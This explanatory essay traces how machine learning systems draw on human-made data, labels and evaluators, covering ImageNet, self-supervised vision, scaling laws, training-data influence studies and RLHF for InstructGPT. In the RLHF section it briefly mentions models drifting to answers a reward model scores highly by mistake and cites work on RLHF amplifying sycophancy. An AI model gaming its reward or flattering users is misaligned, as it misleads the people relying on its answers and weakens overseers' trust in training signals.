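# Where Machine Learning Systems Get Their Capabilities: Human Data, Labels and Evaluators

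## What does it mean to ask where a capability comes from?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples or scores instead of from rules that a programmer writes out. Machine learning systems now translate languages, recognise faces, play Go and prove theorems. People contribute to all of them, in different ways and amounts. For example, people wrote the text that a language model learns from, and others may have graded its answers or written the program that graded them. People disagree about how much of the resulting ability comes from these contributions and how much comes from computation, and part of the disagreement is about what the question means.

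A capability is what a system can do on a class of tasks, given a stated number of attempts and amount of computation. These limits are part of the definition because a system that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will usually look incapable if it gets only one.

### How a model gets its numbers

A model is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model that names photographs, for example, takes in a grid of pixel values, multiplies and adds, and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 possible names. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training changes the parameters to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how bad the output is. For naming photographs, a common loss is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct name. A model that gives all 1,000 names the same probability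 has p = 0.001 and a loss of about 6.9. At p = 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at p = 1 it is zero. The training program uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss. It changes them all slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

There are several ways to set up such a fit. One is to hide part of an example, such as the next word of a sentence, and fit the model to predict it. Nobody has to annotate anything, because the hidden part is the answer. Language models start this way, in a long phase called pretraining, and the model at the end of that phase is called the base model. Another way is to fit the model to match labels, which are answers or judgements that people attached to examples, such as "cat" for a photograph.

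Reinforcement learning can train a model without correct answers to copy. The model produces an output, something gives it a score, called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Evolutionary algorithms also use scores, but they make many altered copies of a candidate, keep the ones that score best, and alter those again. This requires no calculus, so the candidate can be anything a computer can copy and change, including another program. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring during training, whether a person, a learned model, a program or a rule.

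People can therefore contribute in four ways: they make examples, attach labels, act as evaluators or build them, and design the system. Design includes choosing the task, the rules of a game, the architecture (how the parts of the function connect) and the space of candidates that a search may explore, as well as tuning the system after looking at results. A system can do without one of these contributions and rely heavily on another, so a system trained without human examples may still depend on other human input. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had no human games to copy, but its designers gave it the rules, which determine who has won.

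### Three senses of "comes from"

The question of where a capability comes from can be about causal history, meaning which people and processes contributed to the system. It can also be about counterfactual need, meaning how much capability would be lost if the system were trained again without a given input. Or it can be about information, meaning how many bits an input could have carried into the model. An input with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit.

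Causal history, counterfactual contribution and information content can give different answers about the same case. Suppose volunteers write out 5,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers, with the answers, and a small network trained on their sheets learns to multiply. By causal history, the skill comes from the volunteers. But their counterfactual contribution is zero, because a calculator could have filled in the same sheets. Each answer is a whole number between 100 and 9,801, which could carry a little over 13 bits, so the 5,000 answers could carry about 66,000 bits. Now suppose the network's owner uses the calculator, but the exercise contains an unfamiliar symbol, and one volunteer has to explain whether it means "multiply" or "add". The reply carries one bit, but if it is wrong, the network learns to add instead of multiply.

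Experiments can test the counterfactual sense most directly, but their results can mislead. If either the volunteers or the calculator would be enough, the capability disappears only when both are removed. If a system needs two inputs together, removing either one destroys the capability, so each seems to account for all of it. The contributions therefore need not add up to 100%, and a statement like "60% data, 40% computation" means little until someone says which experiment would produce those figures. The result also depends on what replaces the missing input and whether the altered system gets the same amount of computation as the original.

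Bit counts are flawed in a different way, because they are only upper limits and include bits that are useless for the task. They also don't account for what the learner could have worked out unaided. For example, somebody who already knows how to multiply gains nothing from the volunteers' sheets.

### The 2012 ImageNet classifier

The network that won the ImageNet image recognition challenge in 2012 is a good example because the people involved documented most of its inputs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a model with 60 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

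The people who took the photographs in ImageNet were not making training data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) says the candidate images came from Flickr and search engines. For each class, the collectors searched for its name, then for expanded versions ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound"), then for translations into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The photographs they found were already partly labelled, because a search for "whippet" mostly finds pictures that somebody has put words near. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that automated tools assigned the initial labels from the descriptions and categories at the image's source.

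The classes came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words by meaning, and from a series of decisions by the organisers. ImageNet covers 21,841 WordNet concepts. For the first challenge, in 2010, the organisers drew concepts at random and then filtered out the obscure ones by hand. In 2011, when they added a task of locating objects, they dropped classes like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with breeds of dog, which brought the number of breeds to 120. If the winning network was good at telling terriers apart, it was partly because of this choice.

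Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, confirmed the labels. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), a worker received one concept, such as "Burmese cat", with its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images. The worker picked out the images that matched, accepting or rejecting a name rather than supplying one. Several people voted on each image, and harder classes needed more votes (perhaps five for a Burmese cat, and far fewer for a cat). When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) classes this labour as "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined.

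The organisers also set the test. They withheld the labels of 100,000 photographs, and entrants sent their predictions to a server for scoring. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed the network. Its five convolutional layers apply the same small detectors at every position in the image, which builds in the assumption that an ear looks the same wherever it appears. The researchers also chose a method to keep the network from merely memorising its training photographs, and wrote fast code to run it on graphics processors. Nobody supplied the values of the 60 million parameters or any rule for recognising a whippet.

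This way of training needed the labels, because without a correct name there is no p and the loss is undefined. But the labels can carry very little information. Picking one name out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the labels of all 1,281,167 training photographs come to at most 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. An uncompressed colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes up 1.6 million bits, so nine photographs take up more bits than all the labels combined. Most of those pixel bits have no bearing on what the object is, so the comparison does not show that the network learned more from the photographs than from the labels. It does suggest looking for a way of training that gets more out of the photographs themselves.

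### Dropping the labels and keeping the photographs

Self-supervised vision models learn from images without labels. A recent example is Meta's DINOv3, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). The training program cuts ten crops from a photograph, two large and eight small, and feeds them to two versions of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The loss is high when the two give different descriptions of the same photograph. A second part of the loss trains the student to reproduce the teacher's description of patches hidden from the student. A third pushes the descriptions of different photographs apart. To keep the loss low, the network has to detect what a dog's ear and the whole dog have in common, which it can do without the word "dog".

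The photographs still come from people. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation. They used a clustering program to group similar images and sample evenly across the groups, which left 1,689 million. They then added images that resembled those in chosen datasets, along with several public datasets in full. One of those was the ImageNet challenge set, and batches made up only of its photographs took up 10% of training. The training data therefore still includes the pictures that the Mechanical Turk workers approved, but without their labels.

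The researchers also ran a counterfactual test of the selection step. They trained the model on differently chosen photographs, for a fifth of the usual number of steps, and compared the scores:

| Training photographs | ImageNet classes | iNaturalist species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval of similar images only | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
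| Full mix | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection makes little difference on ImageNet and a very large difference on landmarks. Some of the ImageNet gain may come from ImageNet's own photographs, which are in the full mix. The clustering result is harder to explain this way, since that method had no target dataset to match. But the method still depended on earlier human choices, because it measured similarity with DINOv2, the previous model in the series, which its makers had trained on curated images.

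Labels are still needed to name what an image shows or to score the network. To get the ImageNet figures in the table, the researchers froze the network and trained one simple layer on top of it using ImageNet's labelled photographs. They also kept one change to the architecture after seeing that it improved results on labelled benchmarks, so labels influenced the main network's design even though they never enter the loss that trains it. Siméoni and colleagues also applied the same algorithm to satellite images, which no photographer composed. People contribute less to these images, though they still built the satellites and chose which images to keep.

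### Checking an answer and finding one

People have to make photographs and labels one at a time. An evaluator can take much less work, because one short program can score any number of answers, including answers its author could never have found. In factoring, for example, someone who tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find the two primes whose product is 8,633, but someone who is given the answer, 89 × 97, needs only one multiplication to check it.

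The gap is much wider for larger numbers. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit number, the largest from a well-known set of challenge numbers that anyone had factored by then. Trying primes in order would have meant going through more than 10¹³² of them. Even with far better methods, the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor for thirty years), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Anyone with a laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second.

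Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. The general question, known as the P versus NP problem, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. This was still open in late November 2026, just after AI systems had proved an algebraic relative of it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was then 96% confident that the answer is no, as he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

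Because of this gap, people can give a machine learning system a standard for judging solutions without giving it a solution. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as another example and argues that such tasks have become central now that reinforcement learning works broadly. But a checker alone may not be enough to train a model. If a model guesses 135-digit numbers at random, it will in practice never pass the test, so every reward will be zero and nothing will indicate which guesses were better. Something else has to make success feasible, and in Weis's case that was factoring software that people had already written, which the AI model Claude helped to adapt. Checking is also not always easier than solving. Writing a program may take an afternoon, while showing that it never fails on any input can take far longer.

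Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that machines will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, and that their dependence on human data is ending. The opposing view is that nearly everything important in these systems came from people, as text, judgements, tests or designs, and that computation would have little to work on without those inputs.

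## What do language models take from human text?

The view that nearly everything machine learning systems can do came from people looks strongest for language models, because they are pretrained to predict text that people wrote. That text includes spellings, dates, mistakes and ways of solving equations. Researchers have tried to find out which of these a model picks up, and how much text that takes.

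### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token comes to about 0.8 English words on average. During pretraining, the model gets the beginning of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it produces these probabilities for the sentence "Dante was born in Florence":

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability p | −ln p |
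|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | was | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Dante was | born | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Dante was born | in | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Dante was born in | Florence | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average of the last column, 1.28, is the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the same calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is 3.6, so the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.6 equally likely tokens.

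A model equally good at English grammar that had learned nothing about Dante might give "Florence" a probability of only 0.01, and its loss on the sentence would then be 2.26. Learning that Dante was born in Florence therefore lowers the loss, just as learning that "in" often follows "born" does. In a document that contains "(7 − 4) × 7 = 21", being able to do the arithmetic lowers the loss on the last token. The text doesn't need labels showing which tokens depend on grammar, history or arithmetic.

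In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that the field's other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts text better can store it in a smaller file.

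### What ten times more text buys

In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The team then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Much of E remains because writing is unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "I really like".

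The constants that the team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed, and the team had also rounded the exponents too heavily. The old constants implied that the best use of a computing budget was about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had used 20. The new fit agrees with the figure of 20:

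L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, this gives:

| Training tokens | Loss from lack of text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0.175 | 2.073 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.899 |

Each tenfold increase in text divides the loss from lack of text by 10^0.3658, or about 2.32. This removes 57% of that loss, so each increase removes a smaller amount than the last. Going from 1.4 to 14 trillion tokens lowers the total loss by 0.043, or about 2%, compared with 0.068 under the 2022 constants. On a 1,000-token passage, the 0.043 reduction would save 62 bits out of roughly 2,850.

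Ten times more parameters would lower the loss by about the same amount, 0.045. Either change requires about ten times more computation, because training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Part of the gain from more text therefore comes from the added computation.

The fit used models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations. The parameter counts were another possible source of error, because the sizes Hoffmann's team reported don't match the standard formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the key results hold under three ways of counting parameters.

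### Facts and how often people wrote them down

D, the number of training tokens, doesn't distinguish between kinds of text. To connect abilities with particular documents, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to find the names of people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did.

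People who could see the relevant background text did best on the facts with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. Then they picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the matching documents and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

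This counterfactual test is imprecise. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. When the researchers checked 300 matched documents by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant, so many of the deleted documents had nothing to do with the answer. Still, the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, and a shorter training run would not easily explain a drop in performance concentrated on the well-documented facts.

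In another experiment, Kandpal and colleagues tested reading separately from knowledge of facts by placing the relevant Wikipedia paragraph before each question. The models' accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. So the models had learned from text in general how to find an answer in a paragraph, even on subjects hardly anyone had written about.

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for rare facts and estimated that a model like BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. Their estimate was for models that went through their training text about once, and the number of documents containing a fact may not be the only thing that matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model learns a fact well enough to retrieve it when the training text states it in varied wordings. If so, engineers can make some facts easier to learn by having a program reword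 existing documents that contain them.

### Procedures and the documents that demonstrate them

A model can't answer every arithmetic question from memory, because there are too many. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind such answers. Deleting one document at a time and retraining would have required millions of training runs, so they used influence functions, which use calculus to estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. In a separate check, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

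The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 questions that needed simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each of the model's answers.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search found documents outside the top 500 that contained an intermediate result.

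The most influential documents for mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method. For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents included the formula or a program that applies it in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. One such document was a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as expected from its share of the training data.

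Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant and partly because subtracting small numbers shouldn't require rare documents. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. They tested elementary mathematics, so the results may not hold for other kinds of reasoning. They don't rule out that models recall some answers from memory, especially to test questions that appear many times in the training data.

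If the finding is right, human documents help language models in different ways. A page about Dante mainly helps a model answer questions about Dante, while a page that shows how to find a slope helps it with any two points, including pairs that nobody has written down. Both pages are human input, but the slope formula follows from mathematics, whereas Dante's birthplace is a contingent fact that no amount of computation would reveal.

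### Better text or better algorithms?

Much of the work on training data since 2019 has gone into choosing and cleaning text that was already on the web, and the choice strongly affects how well models perform. *Physics of Language Models* compares three corpora using runs by the chip company Nvidia, in which models with 8 billion parameters each trained on a trillion tokens. Their average scores on ten tests were 60.1 with Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. This spread of about seven points is larger than the gain from the architectural improvement the paper proposes. Nemotron-CC-HQ also contains pages that a language model has rewritten, so some of its advantage may come from synthetic data.

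Better text may also explain much of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the fall at "several times per year". The estimates it collects range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

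GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency every year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Few people think new algorithms alone could produce such a gain, and the two models' designs are fairly similar. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data has a much larger effect than most changes to the algorithm, and that estimates based only on computation leave this out.

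Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text corpora from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, was selected from far more of the web, using a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The newer text cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

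If these gains were independent, they would combine to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 design and corpus directly with those from 2025, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two improvements may partly overlap, or the method may be too noisy to measure them well.

Patel and Han also give reasons why the result might not hold for large models. Their biggest runs used only 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A small model has limited capacity, so filtering out low-quality text may help it more than it would help a large one. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in English prose, which favors models trained on filtered web pages and may explain why models trained on the Pile, a corpus with many legal opinions, patents and scientific papers, did poorly. Many design improvements also keep very large training runs from failing, a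 benefit that a small experiment cannot show.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which a few changes to the algorithm have mattered much more as training runs have grown. It compares the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer and later refinements reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations gives a reduction of over 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, one hundred-thousandth of that scale.

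Most of that saving comes from the Transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's proportions, which meant training smaller models on more text. The switch counts as an algorithmic improvement because the computing budget stays the same, but it works by training on more human writing per parameter.

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from model designs, all of which already used Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gains from the core learning algorithm since 2018 at probably under tenfold, also excluding the Transformer. The two sides disagree mostly about the largest scale, where nobody has published the same kind of controlled experiment. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), doesn't help much because it doesn't separate the effect of text from that of computation.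 It credited 60–95% of gains to increased computation and training data combined, and 5–40% to new algorithms.

Recent figures from OpenAI also don't show why its models improved. Pachocki published the losses of 13 of the company's base models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from more computation, better text or better design. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

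Better data can improve models without people contributing more writing. Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Later engineers selected better data from much the same human text, often using trained models as filters.

### The supply of text and the cost of writing it

The limited supply of human text restricts what filtering can achieve. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text more than once. They give an 80% chance that language models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

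The date when human text runs out depends on how companies train their models. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so companies often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that exceeding that ratio by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025. In 2022, they had estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that models can be trained on the same text several times with little harm.

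Running out of human text might matter less than it seems. In the corrected formula, lack of text would add only about 0.01 to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, so more text of the same kind could hardly improve the model. This estimate extrapolates to 600 times more text than was used to train any of the models the formula was fitted to. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so learning a fact that comes up once in a billion words barely changes it. More text could still help models learn such facts, but probably slowly. Kandpal and colleagues expect only small gains in accuracy from collecting, for example, five times more text. Different collections also tend to cover the same facts. Across five corpora, the document counts for trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

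Almost nobody wrote this text to train a model, and few of the writers were paid by the companies that used it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, writing the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For example, a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. At 1,000 words an hour and $10 an hour, writing them would take 800 million hours and cost $8 billion.

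These figures measure labour, not how much each document contributes to the model. Thousands of pages repeat that Dante was born in Florence, and the last of them adds almost nothing. Developers also throw away much of what they collect. A company that had to pay for its text would commission far less and choose it more carefully. The estimate is still useful as a measure of how much human work companies got without paying for it, which a comparison of computing budgets leaves out.

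### Are language models a cultural technology?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that because large models depend on human writing, people should see them as a technology for using information that others have accumulated, rather than primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

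The way pretraining works strongly supports this view. A model lowers its loss by matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If most documents give an outdated height for Mount Everest, the model assigns that height a higher probability than the current one. The experiments on facts also support this view, since accuracy rises with how often people recorded a fact and drops when researchers delete those records from the training data. Even the method for finding a slope seems to come from pages where somebody explained it.

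The comparison with markets makes the view harder to refute. A market price combines what many traders know separately, and no trader has to know the result in advance. So Farrell and colleagues don't have to claim that models only repeat sentences. A model could combine what thousands of people wrote into an answer that none of them gave and still be a social technology in their sense.

But readers who use a library or a printed book have to do the thinking themselves. A student who finds the slope formula in a textbook still has to apply it to new points, whereas a language model also applies the formula. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models they studied reasoned in a way unlike retrieval. This counts against comparing language models to a library, but less against comparing them to a market.

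The source of an ability also doesn't determine what kind of thing has it. People learn language, arithmetic and Dante's birthplace from other people, yet we don't call people a cultural technology. To classify models as one, Farrell and colleagues therefore need another difference between people and models, such as models' lack of their own motives. Studies of training documents can't establish that difference, and it could change as companies train models to pursue tasks.

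Pachocki agrees with Farrell and colleagues that language models get their abilities from being fitted to an enormous corpus. Pachocki calls the result intelligence, which later methods harness, while they see it as a new way of passing on what people know. The disagreement matters most when a model produces something that was not in the corpus, such as the recent proof of an algebraic relative of P versus NP. A defender of their view can say that the proof combines methods that mathematicians had published. But a model can look for a proof without further work from the mathematicians whose papers it trained on, unlike a market, which needs its traders to keep trading.

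## What do human examples and ratings add after pretraining?

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request isn't always a response that fulfils it. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, the model produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on examples and ratings from about 40 contractors, wrote about the frog. Over 96% of the further training data was in English, so the model must have learned its French during pretraining. Post-training, meaning any training after pretraining, changed how the model responded to the French request.

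### Learning a reward from comparisons

InstructGPT's training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't easily demonstrate it or write a program to score it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on simulated robots and video games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model, a network that gives each clip a score r, to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

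P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) means e raised to the power r. If two clips have the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If one clip scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. The loss is −ln P for the choice the person made, so fitting the model raises the preferred clip's score and lowers the other's. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning program trained the robot to produce high-scoring behaviour, and people compared clips of its latest attempts.

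With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true reward functions. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program improved on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. A hopping robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

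In the racing game Enduro, a program trained on human ratings did better than one trained on the game's own score with a standard learning algorithm. An untrained program rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it can learn little from the score. The raters tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, so the program could learn from that progress.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

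In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began by having contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to predict these demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these pairs.

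The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts without any human answers or ratings. The model wrote an answer y to a prompt x, the reward model scored it, and the training program adjusted the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalises drift from that starting point. An answer that has become ten times more probable, for example, loses 2.3β from its reward. Without the penalty, the model could wander off to strange answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. The main InstructGPT models also kept training on some pretraining text, because RLHF alone had made them worse at several reading and translation benchmarks.

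Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model took about 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

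Some of this improvement was possible without further training. Adding a few well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won from 85% to 71%.

### How much can the ratings carry?

There are 9! = 362,880 ways to rank nine answers without ties, so a ranking carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. Rankings for 33,000 prompts therefore carry at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. The real figure is lower, because a ranking of four answers carries at most 4.6 bits and because two contractors made the same choice only about 73% of the time. If that rate were the same for every pair, one contractor's choice would carry only 0.16 bits of information about another's.

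The demonstrations can carry more information. All 13,000 would come to about 460 kilobytes if they averaged 100 tokens each and a model could compress them as well as Chinchilla is predicted to compress ordinary text.

InstructGPT's ratings contain at most 76 kilobytes of information, which is too little to hold the vocabulary and grammar of French, the rules of several programming languages and everything else the model could write about. But training can produce a great deal that isn't in the ratings. For each pair of clips in the backflip experiment, a person could choose the first, choose the second, call them equal or decline to compare them. Recording one of these four choices takes two bits, so all 900 comparisons fit in 225 bytes. The robot's parameters started out random, so it had no backflip for the ratings to bring out. It found the movements by practising in a simulator, using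 the ratings to tell which attempts were better.

A few bits of information about an evaluator can also matter when researchers choose among finished models. Picking the best of eight training runs conveys at most three bits about the evaluator, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that this choice can still be associated with a large difference in score.

Whether RLHF gives a language model new skills, as it did for the robot, depends partly on the drift penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the answer probabilities that maximise the reward minus the penalty:

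π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF therefore reweights the answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a good answer 1% of the time, the reward model scores it 5 points above all the others, and β is 1. RLHF then multiplies the odds of the good answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to about 60%. That is a large gain in capability for a user who asks once, but almost none for a user who can ask 500 times and pick out the best answer.

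In the formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Language models give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in theory RLHF could make any answer common. But a very improbable answer, like a correct random guess at a 135-digit factor, will almost never come up and earn a reward unless training first makes a partial version of it more likely. The raters did this with overtaking in Enduro.

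### Does post-training only change style?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use. *LIMA* (2023) proposed this hypothesis and fine-tuned a model, also called LIMA, on 1,000 examples. The model's answers were preferable to those of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples, and to a lesser extent to those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time.

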